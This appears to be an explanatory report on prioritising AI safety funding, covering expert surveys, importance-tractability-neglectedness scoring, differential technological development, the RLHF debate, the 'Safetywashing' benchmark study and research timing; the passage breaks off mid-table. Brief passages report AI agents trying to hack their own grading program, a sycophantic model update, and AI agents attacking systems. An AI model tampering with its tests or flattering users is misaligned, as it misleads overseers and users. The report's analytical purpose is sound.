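| 49 | Monitoring and verification built into hardware | 3.57 | 3.50 | 12.50 |
| 76 | Mathematics of how training finds a good model | 2.00 | 2.33 | 4.67 |

Respondents favoured measuring AI systems over fixing them. Six of the top ten areas concerned better tests for dangerous capabilities, while debate, an alignment method, came 32nd. Hardware monitoring, which could help inspectors check an AI agreement, came 49th and was among the ten areas on which respondents disagreed most.

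These rankings are weak evidence. The top area's importance score comes from three people. Respondents mostly rated fields they knew, and because their answers were anonymous, O'Brien and colleagues could not check whether respondents favoured their own work. The bar of 100 deaths is so far below extinction that an area could score 5 for importance and do little to reduce existential risk. A donor also cannot put the ratings into the formula above, since a 4 for tractability does not mean twice as much progress per dollar as a 2. Tests of whether AI can automate AI research received too few ratings to appear in the ranking, although companies now expect AI to do this soon.

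### Comparing technical work with governance

O'Brien and colleagues deliberately left out governance, and larger projects have not filled the gap. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts assessed how severe various risks are, but not how well anyone could reduce them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) sets out research goals, but its contributors did not all agree on how to rank them. They did agree that technical solutions alone would be "far from sufficient". They wrote that researchers had known for years how to mitigate some prominent incidents of the previous year, but that market incentives had not been enough to prevent them.

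The most direct comparison is *Survey of AI safety leaders* (2026), which reports answers from 59 people who attended a private meeting on existential risk. Each could choose up to three fields that most needed significantly more resources. Advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy, and relations between China and the United States were chosen most often. Only 15 per cent chose technical safety research, which ranked tenth of 14. When asked about risks instead of fields, respondents who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards spending more on misaligned AI, while those who expected it later leaned towards spending less.

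One respondent explained that every risk on the list deserved far more support, so they based their answers mainly on neglectedness. If others reasoned the same way, a low rank for technical research does not mean they thought it unimportant. A commenter objected that the organisers had invited people who already held similar views and given them memos arguing for some of the same priorities. The organisers replied that attendees' votes soon determined which memos were prominent. Even so, the sample left out many people who think about these risks.

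*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) compares policy and technical measures in a narrower field, the security of AI systems. More than 20 leaders and experts ranked the same measures by importance and by cost-effectiveness, and no measure made the top three on both lists. They ranked a national strategy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging AI as the most important. A shared library of security tools and guidance, which is less ambitious but much easier to build, ranked first for cost-effectiveness, followed by standards for hiring experts to attack AI systems as a test. Gekker and two co-authors work for a company that sells such tests, a conflict of interest that the paper discloses.

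Actual prices are scarcer. *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking* asked a blog's readers to value various goods in units of one extra alignment researcher. The median of 50 usable responses put a researcher at $125,000. Respondents valued a modest improvement in US AI policy, from the 50th to the 55th percentile of possible outcomes, about the same as $8.1 million for a good grantmaker. One commenter thought this absurdly low for a government with a $6 trillion budget and authority over the leading AI companies. Another reported that $100,000 was four or five times the cost of adding one person to the training programme used in the question. Training may be less of a bargain than this suggests, because the last person admitted may be weaker than the typical graduate and other organisations also help to prepare that person.

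Michael Dickens reached a firmer conclusion in a report for the research group Rethink Priorities. He chose policy advocacy over technical research, chiefly because it is more neglected and receives much less money. The report's quick estimate was that spending on implementing safety policies is less than 10 per cent of all safety research spending. Dickens conceded that neither approach was likely to prevent extinction, but he thought policy had the better chance because regulation was popular with the public and California's legislature had passed a major AI safety bill, although the governor vetoed it. He had no background in policy and had made no serious estimate of how much work was going into each area, so his claim that policy receives less money is more reliable than the 10 per cent figure.

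### Objections to scoring

Critics say that the factors overlap. If other donors have already paid for the cheap alignment projects, the field is both less neglected and less tractable, and a careless scorer will count the same fact twice. The ratios prevent this, but anyone who can fill in all three already knows what another $1 million would achieve. A donor who can estimate that directly should do so, but the question is often too vague. It is still difficult to guess what solving alignment would be worth, what doubling the field would achieve and how much the field spends, but each guess is easier to check.

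Treaties present a different problem because they may achieve nothing until they are complete. Cotton-Barratt's model also assumes a threshold, but its expected returns are smooth only because nobody knows where the threshold is. When the threshold is known, as when a slowdown needs the agreement of two particular governments, a score based on a 1 per cent increase in effort would be close to zero, even if ten times the effort would be an excellent investment. It makes more sense to score the whole campaign and find out who will pay for the rest of it.

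Scores for tractability can also push money towards work with visible results. O'Brien and colleagues asked about measurable progress within two years and acknowledged that this put slower research at a disadvantage. One respondent worried that forecasting new AI abilities, the survey's top-ranked area, might also help developers create them, and neither rating would capture that harm. 80,000 Hours suggests using expected value to counter the bias against long shots, but this helps only if the scorer is willing to put a number on the long shot. O'Brien and colleagues also recommended larger two-to-five-year programmes for security work that respondents considered vital but too big for $10 million.

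Sometimes nobody works on a problem because nobody can solve it. 80,000 Hours therefore counts neglect in a problem's favour only if others are avoiding it for bad reasons. Commercial incentives are one way to tell whether they are. *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium* (2026) argues that AI companies fund safety until another dollar spent on it earns them no more than a dollar spent elsewhere. An outsider who does similar work changes little, because the companies can then do less of it themselves. Policy advocacy and more ambitious safety research are less likely to replace work that companies would have funded anyway. The same is probably true of compliance checking, because few companies want to pay to be inspected.

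The most practical difficulty is that donors fund projects rather than problems. 80,000 Hours admits that a carefully chosen narrow problem usually scores higher than a broad one. Malaria, for instance, looks more pressing than global health, which includes it, so someone can make a favourite cause look better by defining it differently. 80,000 Hours also says that the best people in a field often have 10 to 100 times the impact of the median, which would outweigh the eightfold difference in the invented example. Scores are therefore better for deciding where to look than for deciding what to fund. Coefficient Giving uses its criteria this way. It begins with a quick investigation, then consults more experts and sometimes makes small grants to learn what opportunities exist, before it looks for a specialist to run a programme.

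### Scoring the five sample options

The scores below are rough judgements.

| Option | Importance | Tractability | Neglectedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | Very high | Uncertain, with roughly logarithmic returns | Low for work that companies already fund, higher for ambitious approaches |
| Verified international slowdown | Very high | Disputed, and may require a large campaign | High for advocacy |
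| Defensive technology | High, unless one hostile AI could overwhelm it | Good, with fairly steady returns | Low where customers already pay for it |
| Training new researchers | Depends on what they go on to do | Good | Moderate, since talent is scarcer than money |
| Methods for checking compliance | High if governments want an agreement | Moderate, though experts disagree about hardware | High |

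The foundation should probably spend its next dollar on compliance checking or advocacy rather than on the kind of alignment research that companies already do. But separate scores don't show how much a slowdown and the methods for checking it depend on each other, so the foundation should also score them as a pair. The government would need another set of scores because its scarce resource is ministers' attention, and ministers might be neglecting a problem that receives plenty of money.

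### Karnofsky's playbook

In 2023, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Coefficient Giving, offered a "playbook" of measures against misaligned AI instead of a single plan or a precise ranking. Its four parts were alignment research, standards and monitoring, AI companies that are successful and careful, and information security.

For each part, Karnofsky considered what a small improvement might do and whether a very large success could put humanity in a good position even if the other three went badly. A small advance in alignment could be enough if the first AI systems of roughly human ability are fairly easy to align. A large advance would be a cheap method that also works on systems far more capable than people. Even standards that companies can partly evade might make them more careful. Better security could make it hard for a foreign state to steal a powerful model, but he didn't expect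 it to make up for failure in the other parts. He considered helping careful AI companies the riskiest part. He also disclosed that his wife was president of Anthropic and owned significant shares in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

Karnofsky recognised that people who expect all four measures to fail will want something more like a plan. The playbook also gives the foundation no way to divide its $100 million, and it has no separate category for training researchers or for defending hospitals and power grids. But it doesn't depend on tractability figures that nobody has.

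Logarithmic returns give some support to this looser approach. They make it best to divide a whole field's money in proportion to importance × tractability, so every option with a reasonable chance of helping gets something. Moderate errors in the proportions do little harm. If one option deserves twice as much as another and donors split the money equally, they do as much good as they would with an ideal split of a budget about 5.5 per cent smaller. Leaving an option with almost nothing does much more harm, because the first dollars spent on it would have done the most good.

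## Differential technological development compared with direct safety work

Differential technological development means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones, so that protection arrives first. Scoring each option separately leaves out this order of arrival. A vaccine that is ready a month before an outbreak can prevent it, while the same vaccine a year later can only limit the damage. Alignment research is itself a protective technology, although people often contrast direct safety work with differential development. The choice is therefore between alignment research and other ways of changing the order, such as slowing the development of more capable AI or building defences against it.

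### From nanotechnology to AI

Bostrom introduced the term "differential technological development" in *Existential Risks* (2002). He thought it was probably impossible to prevent the development of a technology with large commercial potential, because no ban would be fully effective in a world of many independent powers. An imperfect ban is good enough for chemicals that destroy ozone, but a single violation could be fatal if the technology is a tiny machine that copies itself in the wild. People can still influence how fast technologies develop and in what order. In biotechnology, Bostrom wanted to speed up vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors, and to delay biological weapons for as long as possible.

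He also named superintelligence as a technology especially worth promoting. He argued that humanity would have to face its dangers eventually, and that an early superintelligence could help against other threats, above all nanotechnology. In *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2024) suspected that few people today would count work on superintelligence as protective. He wondered how much such judgements depend on which danger people are worried about at the time.

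Yudkowsky considered whether AI or nanotechnology should come first by asking whether each would help with the other. He argued that a friendly AI would help people survive nanotechnology, but nanotechnology would not make a friendly AI easier to build. Nanotechnology would supply enormous computing power, which makes AI easier to build but not safer. For the same reason, he considered growth in computing power harmful on balance.

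His answer assumes that the AI is friendly. In 2012 his colleagues Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon turned that assumption into a goal, which they called differential intellectual progress. Within AI research, they wanted work on the scientific and philosophical problems of safety to outpace work on capabilities, so that people would learn to build safe superhuman AI before they could build any other kind.

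### State risks and step risks

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) distinguished two kinds of risk that affect how much people should hurry. *State vs. step risk* explains that a state risk lasts as long as people stay in some situation, so there is some reason to end it quickly. For example, a large asteroid is more likely to hit Earth by 2030 than by 2029. A step risk comes from moving into a new situation, and moving more slowly does not generally increase it. Superintelligence is the clearest example of a step risk. Waiting may make that step safer if people use the time to prepare, but it also prolongs every state risk that a safe superintelligence could have ended.

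By 2014 Bostrom judged the state risks to be low compared with the step risk from AI. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a set of reading group notes on his book, this was a big reason he thought fast progress in computer hardware was undesirable. In 2002 he had put much more weight on what an early superintelligence could prevent.

Whether it is safer to hurry or delay advanced AI depends heavily on how much each extra year of research would lower the risk from AI, which is uncertain. *Differential technological development*, published by Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), used a 2008 survey of people at a conference on global catastrophes. Their median estimate was a 19 per cent chance of human extinction by 2100, including 5 percentage points from AI. Spreading the other 14 points evenly over the years from 2015 gives 0.16 points a year. If 20 more years of research would halve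 the risk from AI, each year would lower it by only 0.125 points, so hurrying would be safer. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) guessed instead that a year of alignment research lowers the risk from AI by a whole point, which would make delay much safer.

Neither figure for the value of research was measured, and Open Philanthropy concluded that the net effect of faster AI was unclear. Differential development is attractive partly because it avoids this problem, since better alignment methods and better defences against pandemics help whether superintelligence arrives early or late.

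### Four ways to change the order

*Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) used climate policy as its model, because governments have deliberately sped up low-emission energy to replace more harmful kinds. It distinguished technologies that increase a risk from three kinds that reduce it. In the case of climate change, coal power increases the risk. Carbon capture equipment is a safety technology because it makes a coal plant less harmful, a sea wall is a defensive technology, and a solar panel is a substitute. The journal version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), renamed the strategy but kept these categories.

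| Way to change the order | What it means for AI | Sample option |
|---|---|---|
| Delay the risky technology | Develop more capable AI more slowly | A verified slowdown, supported by methods for checking compliance |
| Advance a safety technology | Make the AI systems themselves safe | Alignment research |
| Advance a defensive technology | Protect the things that an AI or its user might attack | Defensive technology |
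| Advance a substitute | Build a less dangerous kind of AI that does much the same work | None of the five |

Training new researchers could help with any of these.

Alignment research is most useful if superintelligence is coming soon, because it is the only one of the sample options that could make a superintelligence safe. Defences can work even if the developer is careless. A slowdown is useful mainly because it gives people time to work on both.

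Defence has the longest history. Sandberg's *Differential Technology Development* traces the idea to the Mohists, a school of thought in ancient China that tried to dissuade rulers from attacking their neighbours and taught cities how to withstand sieges, to make aggressive war impractical. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, revived this approach in 2023 as "d/acc", or defensive acceleration. He favoured defences that need no powerful authority to run them, such as cleaner indoor air and more secure software. In 2025 he added a fallback in case defence fell short. Governments would first make people legally liable for the harm their AI did and, if that failed, be ready to cut the world's available computing power by 90 per cent or more for a year or two.

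Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) proposed using AI itself as a source of protective technology. Forethought, a research organisation, picked out three groups of tools:

- tools that help people see problems coming, such as AI forecasters and fact-checkers;
- tools that help people reach and keep agreements, such as automated negotiators and AI inspectors that can verify a treaty without leaking secrets;
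- tools aimed at particular risks, such as automated alignment research, better information security and screening for dangerous pathogens.

A funder could speed up the development of such tools by collecting training data, writing tests that developers can aim for, or persuading AI companies to provide computing power. Forethought argued that even a small head start could mean a protective ability arrives before the danger it counters. It recommended that around 30 per cent of people working on existential risk make this their focus immediately, and thought that more than half might eventually do so. Both figures are judgements rather than calculations.

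Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* also considered safer types of AI, which would belong in the last row of the table, and slowing down risky types. Forethought favored including a slowdown among the approaches, but thought it was less promising and less neglected than building useful tools.

### An illustration: what a month is worth

A month's delay and a new alignment method are hard to compare directly. One way is to convert both into amounts of safety work.

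Suppose that the amount of safety work people do each year grows exponentially at rate *g*, and that they have until some deadline, such as the arrival of superintelligence, to do it. If they are doing *w* units of work a year when the deadline comes, they will have done *w*/*g* units altogether. A short delay of *D* years just before the deadline lets them do about *wD* more. As a share of all the work so far, that is:

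*wD* ÷ (*w*/*g*) = *gD*

If safety work doubles every year, *g* is ln 2, or about 0.69, and one month adds 0.69/12, or about 6 per cent, to everything the field has done. The share is this large because a field that doubles every year does half of all its work in the last year. If the work grows by only 25 per cent a year, a month adds about 2 per cent.

The same reasoning applies to safety projects that also speed up AI capabilities. If such a project brings the deadline forward by *D*, the field loses a share of about *gD*, so the project helps only if it adds more than that. With yearly doubling, a project that brings the deadline forward by a week must add more than 1.3 per cent.

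The illustration measures the amount of safety work rather than its results, and with logarithmic returns 6 per cent more work would not lower the risk by 6 per cent. It also assumes that researchers can work normally during the delay. A slowdown that kept them from studying the most capable models would help less. The most doubtful assumption is that safety work accumulates at the same rate regardless of progress in AI. This assumption matters a great deal in the dispute over one of the field's most successful inventions.

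### Did learning from human feedback do more harm than good?

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare or rate an AI's answers, and training makes the AI more likely to give the kind they preferred. Researchers concerned about alignment did much of the early work. OpenAI later used RLHF to train ChatGPT, whose success brought a lot of money into AI.

In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Paul Christiano (2023) defended his decision to work on RLHF at OpenAI. He argued that researchers would struggle to solve harder alignment problems before they had put basic solutions into practice. More ambitious methods, including debate, also build on RLHF. He expected the side effects on capabilities to be small, because safety researchers were a small part of the field and were not trying to speed it up. In a footnote, he guessed that his work on RLHF and early language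 models from 2017 to 2020 had brought powerful AI forward by "a few days".

Oliver Habryka, who leads the team behind the forum LessWrong, thought this was far too low. He estimated that ChatGPT had the same effect as about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, and he attributed most of its success to RLHF. In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Habryka put total investment in AI in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, which made the extra money an increase of 2 to 5 per cent. Christiano was willing to accept an increase of that size. Christiano guessed that the release of ChatGPT had brought AGI forward by one to four weeks, although he did not attribute all of this to RLHF.

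By the test above, the field would lose 0.6 per cent of its work if AGI came three days sooner, and 5 per cent if it came four weeks sooner. Habryka also thought that each dollar ChatGPT attracted sped up AGI three to five times as much as the average dollar invested in AI. With a speed-up of ten weeks, the field would lose about 13 per cent of its work.

Early projects can't make up for such harm through the hours of safety work they contribute directly. If safety work doubles every year and the deadline is March 2028, when OpenAI hopes to have its automated researcher, all the safety work done before 2021 will be about 0.7 per cent of the total. RLHF was one part of that early work, so it could do more good than harm only by making later research more productive, as Christiano said it did. An improvement of a few per cent would outweigh the harm by his own estimates, but not by more pessimistic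 ones.

Christiano's other defence was that little work to reduce AI risk was going on in a typical week of 2018, so losing a week then did not matter much. He is right if the safety field grows in response to AI progress, because faster progress then brings safety researchers in sooner and the lost week is an early one. If the field grows with calendar time instead, the lost week is the last one before the deadline, which under the same assumptions as before would contain about 860 times as much safety work as a week in mid-2018. ChatGPT did draw new people into safety work, which supports Christiano, but it still takes years to train a researcher, however fast AI improves.

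The evidence on how much RLHF improved AI products is also mixed. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 on answers that human reviewers rated highly, and trained its successor, text-davinci-003, with RLHF. Christiano had seen comparisons that showed real but modest gains, but the successor may also have had better training data, so the gains may not all come from RLHF. Habryka pointed to Microsoft's chatbot Sydney, which behaved so badly in early 2023 that he considered it unusable as a product. He took it as a sign of what companies could manage without RLHF, but this relied on Gwern Branwen's guess about how Microsoft had trained it.

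One commenter argued that Christiano's work on RLHF either made no difference, because others would have developed it anyway, or did harm, because they would not have. Christiano replied that doing something sooner does make a difference, and that critics must weigh the harm against the benefits, not just show that it exists. He was right, because if a rival would have invented RLHF six months later, his work brought both the benefits and the harm six months early.

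The calculation leaves out Habryka's concern that ChatGPT set off a race. Companies in a race may neglect safety as well as reach the deadline sooner, and these effects could matter more than a few lost weeks. Judged only by the time lost, early work on RLHF was probably worthwhile, but that doesn't mean every later improvement to RLHF is. Christiano wrote that people should justify such research by showing that it addresses an important failure.

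### Do safety benchmarks measure safety?

A benchmark is a standard test for comparing AI systems. If systems do better on a safety benchmark simply because they are more capable, a company can present gains in capability as progress on safety. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested how often this is possible.

Ren and colleagues gave each model a general capability score based on twelve tests in areas such as mathematics, reasoning and medical knowledge. The score is the first principal component of the results, the single combination of them that best captures how the models differ. It accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation among 26 chat models. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the rankings agreed. A correlation of 100 per cent means the more capable model always gets the better safety score,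 and a negative correlation means more capable models tend to do worse.

| Benchmark | What a high score shows | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | The model recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | It gives the kind of answers people prefer | 78.7% |
| GPQA | It answers very hard science questions | 77.7% |
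| Human jailbreaks | It resists tricks meant to get harmful answers | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | It does not just repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP (biology) | It lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

The capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5 per cent with one another, so the first four safety benchmarks look much like ordinary capability tests. GPQA is included because researchers had proposed using it to study how people could supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Overall, about half of the safety benchmarks were strongly correlated with capability.

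The scoring method can matter as much as the subject being measured. Ren and colleagues tried two measures of how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. The Brier score, which also rewards correct answers, had a 95.5 per cent correlation with accuracy. A measure that scored only this match had a correlation of 20.1 per cent.

Ren and colleagues advised researchers to spend less time on problems that will probably shrink as models improve and more on those that will persist or get worse. This is good advice for donors too, since companies will make their models more capable without grants. But a high correlation between a safety property and general capability does not show that the property will arrive in time, because the two can improve together while safety stays a year behind. A poor benchmark also does not prove that the research behind it is useless, because researchers can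 still compare two methods of supervision on the same model. Ren and colleagues replied that people tend to stop making such careful comparisons once a benchmark becomes popular.

They went further and called alignment theory, which has shaped many of the field's priorities, "a counterproductive paradigm" for research on machine learning. Their correlations show that several popular benchmarks could not distinguish an aligned model from a capable one. That finding does not support so broad a claim, and a theorist could take it as a reason to design better tests.

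The models in the study, such as Llama 3 and Mixtral, are now far behind the leading systems, but later events are consistent with its main findings. Companies routinely cited GPQA scores to show how well their new models could reason. Sycophancy did not go away as models improved, and in April 2025 OpenAI had to withdraw an update to GPT-4o because it flattered users too much. Safety scores also mean little if a system can tamper with the test. OpenAI agents tried to hack into their own grading program in 2026, and more capable systems will be better at tampering.

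### Protective technologies can also be dangerous

Nielsen objects to differential development mainly because it is often hard to say which technologies are protective. A shield against nuclear missiles that seems purely defensive may make a country more willing to strike first, because it no longer fears retaliation. Bostrom listed surveillance as protective in 2002, but Nielsen expected it to increase risk by default. Even a vaccine can help an aggressor that plans to spread the disease, although Nielsen thought vaccines were clearly protective overall.

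The sample options could also be misused. Software that finds security flaws can help attackers as well as defenders. Forethought warned that coordination tools could help a small group seize and keep power, or make threats more credible. Someone could turn an AI inspector into a spy by changing what it reports.

*Beyond Defensive Technology* raises the possibility of technologies that work only when used for defence. Shulman's AI inspector, which could report only evidence of a violation, would come close. For tools that find security flaws, it is probably more practical to control who gets them first, because the order of access determines whether they are protective or dangerous. If hospitals can scan their own software a month before the scanner goes on general sale, they can repair many flaws before attackers find them.

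Nielsen recommended that people with different views keep reassessing whether a technology is protective. He thought this was clear enough for some existing technologies, such as fire-resistant building materials, but that the long-run effects of new ones were much harder to judge. This difficulty matters less for AI now than it did in 2002, because some companies expect to automate AI research within a few years, so funders don't have to guess what will happen in 2060. However, each year of AI progress now brings more surprises than it did then.

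### Competition makes delay harder than acceleration

Competition limits how far anyone can steer technology, because a company that delays a profitable system may lose customers to a rival. Even within one company, shifting resources to other systems can weaken a restriction. Most of the computing power that OpenAI withdrew from Astra went to other models.

Nielsen nevertheless thought Bostrom too dismissive of bans, which can be worth having even if they don't stop everyone, just as house locks are worth having even though they won't stop a determined burglar. He suggested that public opposition had stopped or greatly delayed some kinds of nuclear technology by making them too expensive to pursue. Control over a scarce supply can also slow a technology down. ASML has an effective monopoly on the most advanced machines for printing computer chips, and since 2018 the United States has pressed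 it to restrict sales to China. Nielsen thought a rival might need well over a decade to copy those machines. Delay is therefore more plausible for AI than for software that anyone can write at home.

Speeding up a technology is easier to do alone. Forethought noted that markets will build most of the valuable AI tools before long, so an outsider may advance a popular one by only a few weeks or months. Tools that few customers want could arrive many months or years earlier with help. This is another reason to fund methods for checking compliance, which few companies want to pay for.

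Some protective tools may also speed up AI in general, and the *gD* test applies to them too. Software that automates alignment experiments might also automate capability experiments. If such software brought superintelligence forward by a month, it would have to increase the total amount of safety work by about 6 per cent to offset the lost time. A tool for verifying treaties would speed up AI much less.

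### Does AI help attackers more than defenders?

Defensive technology would be a poor use of resources if attackers always stayed ahead. Yudkowsky feared that they would, because an attack usually requires less sophistication than the defence against it. People used guns for centuries before anyone made a bulletproof vest, and no shield can yet stop a nuclear explosion.

Computer security is the best place to look for evidence about AI. On 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said that attacks with AI agents had risen markedly since September. CyberScoop reported in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) that attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models, or buying illicit access to other models. AI had made their attacks quicker, cheaper and more persistent, but the methods were familiar. The centre thought that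 good security practice would stop almost all the attacks it had seen.

Attackers therefore seem to have gained from AI first, but mostly against people who had not installed existing defences. More money for inventing defences would not have helped those victims much. A foundation could do more good by paying to update software at hospitals that lack the staff to do it. The centre's findings are less informative about the most capable AI, because systems like the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July may find weaknesses that good security practice does not protect against. The centre also could describe only the attacks it knew about.

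The balance may also change as AI gets better at writing software. In *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, the security expert Bruce Schneier wrote that programs generated quickly with AI are generally full of security flaws. If AI learns to write code without flaws, he argued, defenders will have an enormous advantage. Old software will still be in use for years after that, and the period before it is replaced will be the most dangerous. Delaying the release of the strongest attack tools would be especially valuable then, provided that defenders used the delay to replace the old software.

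Software is unusually favourable to defence because a fix costs almost nothing to copy and can reach millions of computers in a day, whereas a new vaccine needs trials, factories and people willing to take it. Evidence from computer security should therefore not make anyone confident about defence against biological weapons.

### What the strategy recommends for the five sample options

The foundation can compare its $100 million with a delay by measuring both in safety work. If the field is spending $1.2 billion a year on safety when the deadline approaches, a one-month delay allows as much extra work as the foundation's whole budget would fund. A $10 million grant that raised the chance of a six-month slowdown by 2 percentage points would be worth slightly more than $10 million of average safety work, because 2 per cent of six months' spending is $12 million. These figures are invented,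 but they show why a grant that only slightly raises the chance of a slowdown can be worth as much as a grant for research.

Methods for checking compliance are also attractive, because a slowdown depends on them. Alignment research remains essential, but the foundation should favour projects on problems that get worse as models become more capable, such as sycophancy or tampering with tests. It should also ask each applicant how much their work might speed up AI development. For defensive technology, it should pay to install existing tools before paying to invent new ones.

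Training new researchers is the option most sensitive to the deadline, but those researchers would make any later delay more productive. The government with one year of attention has less reason to worry about such trade-offs within research. It can begin talks on a slowdown while requiring hospitals to repair their software, since different ministers would handle each.

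## When to do which kind of safety work

A new training programme takes about two years to produce its first researchers, while someone who already knows the field can begin an alignment experiment tomorrow. The programme may lead to far more research in the end if AGI is twenty years away, but it achieves almost nothing if AGI arrives in two. So a donor has to decide when to support each kind of work, as well as which kinds.

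In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project, the philosopher Toby Ord gives one general reason to wait and four to start early.

### Reasons to wait and reasons to start early

The reason to wait is nearsightedness, meaning that people see distant threats less clearly than near ones. Early work is therefore more likely to address the wrong problem. Ord imagined someone who spends ten years making self-improving AI safer, then learns that regulation mattered more or that ordinary AI researchers would have done the work anyway. Yudkowsky's plans for friendly AI similarly became less relevant once developers turned to neural networks.

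Ord's reasons to start early apply to particular kinds of work:

- **Course setting** is finding out whether the whole effort is heading in the right direction. Suppose a field trains only programmers, when it will also need people who can draft treaties. It loses much less if it notices in its second year than in its tenth.
- **Self-improvement** is any lasting gain in ability that needs little upkeep. A researcher who learns machine learning at 25 can use it for longer than one who learns it at 45. Gaining political influence also counts, as does making an organisation less likely to collapse.
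- **Growth** is work that increases the amount of work people do later. An alignment researcher might supervise students who go on to supervise their own. Ord thought that an early hour of building a movement could produce a hundred hours later on, although a movement that grows too fast may change its values or fall apart.
- **Serial depth** matters when one step must finish before the next can start. Researchers need a way to read a model's internal workings before they can test whether it detects deception, and regulators need the test results before they can require it. Ord was least sure of this factor, because examples from business suggested a head start of only a couple of years.

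He thought it quite plausible that research on specific risks had less than a tenth of the value in 2014 that it would have later, while work on growth or course setting had ten times as much. He therefore advised people to concentrate on course setting, self-improvement and growth for the next decade, and to do more research on specific risks in later decades. Money, influence and committed supporters stay useful when plans change, because a movement can redirect them to whatever turns out to matter. He made exceptions for early research that would show whether a risk was real, win academic respect for the subject or help to attract donors.

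The advice depended on how much time was left. Ord used a survey of 174 experts whose median date for a 50 per cent chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040. The median for a subgroup of leading AI researchers was 2050, so the two dates left 25 to 35 years. An effort that grows by 10 per cent a year is 10.8 times as large after 25 years, but only 1.3 times as large after three.

### Cotton-Barratt's two models

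Even if the median estimate for AI's arrival is 2040, AI could arrive much earlier. People in 2035 will be able to prepare for AI that arrives in 2060, but only people working before 2025 could have prepared for AI arriving that year. In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) argued that this was a reason to do more specific research immediately than Ord's factors suggested.

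He compared work on "soon" scenarios, in which roughly human-level AI arrives within 20 years, with work on "later" scenarios, in which it arrives 20 to 70 years away. His direct model assumes that extra work now does not change how much work other people do. It also assumes logarithmic returns, as his 2014 model did. The value of work on the soon problem, relative to work on the later one, is then:

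*p*(soon)/*p*(later) × *n*(soon)/*n*(later) × *r*(later)/*r*(soon)

Here *p* is the probability that AI arrives in that period, *n* is how relevant today's work will be when it does, and *r* is the total work people will have done on the problem by then. The last ratio is inverted because a larger total makes each extra unit of work less valuable.

Cotton-Barratt took median estimates from colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute. They thought AI was 0.22 times as likely to come soon as later, that today's work was 1.5 times as relevant to AI that comes soon, and that ten times as much work in total would go into preparing for AI that comes later. Multiplying these three numbers gives 3.3, so an extra unit of work does about three times as much good when aimed at AI that comes soon.

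His growth model makes the opposite assumption, that work on each problem grows exponentially because past work attracts more. If someone increases all the work ever done on a problem by 1 per cent, the total stays 1 per cent higher until the deadline. With logarithmic returns, that 1 per cent is worth the same whether the deadline is early or late. What matters is how much work people have already done, *h*, because a given amount of new work is a larger percentage of a smaller total:

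*p*(soon)/*p*(later) × *h*(later)/*h*(soon)

The median estimate was that the later problem had received three times as much work so far. Multiplying 0.22 by 3 gives 0.66, so by this estimate work on the later problem is about one and a half times as valuable as work on the earlier one.

An example with invented figures shows why the models disagree. Suppose people have done 100 researcher-years of work on the soon problem and 300 on the later one, and that the totals will eventually reach 1,000 and 10,000. In the direct model, one extra year now adds 0.1 per cent to the first total and 0.01 per cent to the second, a tenfold difference. In the growth model, the extra year multiplies along with the rest of the field, so it adds 1 per cent and 0.33 per cent, a threefold difference. The growth model also leaves out relevance, a further factor of 1.5.

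Neither result is reliable. Eight people estimated the ratio of probabilities, after a discussion, and only five estimated each of the others.

| Ratio | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, soon to later | 0.17 | 0.22 | 1.7 |
| Relevance, soon to later | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Total work, later to soon | 1.4 | 10 | 30 |
| Past work, later to soon | 1 | 3 | 10 |

Combining all the lowest figures in the direct model gives 0.12, and combining all the highest gives 153. Probably no single person held either set of estimates, but Cotton-Barratt noted that switching from one colleague's estimates to another's could reverse the conclusion.

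He expected the truth to lie between the two models and concluded only that both kinds of work were of broadly similar value, so an unusually good project of one kind would beat a typical project of the other. He wanted a portfolio with separate efforts for each case, and leaned slightly towards more work on early AI. He also suspected that people neglected this work out of embarrassment, because even if someone is right to put the chance of AI arriving soon at 1 per cent, twenty years of preparing for it will almost certainly look like a waste afterwards.

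### An illustration with figures for 2026

Cotton-Barratt's "soon" period lasts until 2035, which is later than many people now expect AGI. In this illustration, "early" means AGI by the end of 2030, with 2028 as a typical date, and "late" means AGI after that, with 2038 as a typical date.

In February, the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* found a median estimate of 2030 for when there would be a 25 per cent chance of AGI. It defined AGI as AI able to do more than 90 per cent of the jobs in the 2025 economy, including physical ones. By this estimate, the ratio of the probability of AGI by 2030 to the probability of no AGI by then is 0.25/0.75, or 0.33. Today's research may be twice as relevant to early AGI as to later AGI, because it studies systems that would probably resemble early AGI.

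The ratio of total work depends on how fast the field grows. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) puts the past growth of the effective altruism community, which supports much of the work on existential risk, at 10 to 25 per cent a year. If safety work grows at the midpoint, 17.5 per cent, the total by 2038 will be five times the total by 2028. The direct model then gives 0.33 × 2 × 5, or 3.3, which matches the result from 2015 by coincidence.

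The table changes one input at a time.

| Input | Central figure | Low figure and result | High figure and result |
|---|---|---|---|
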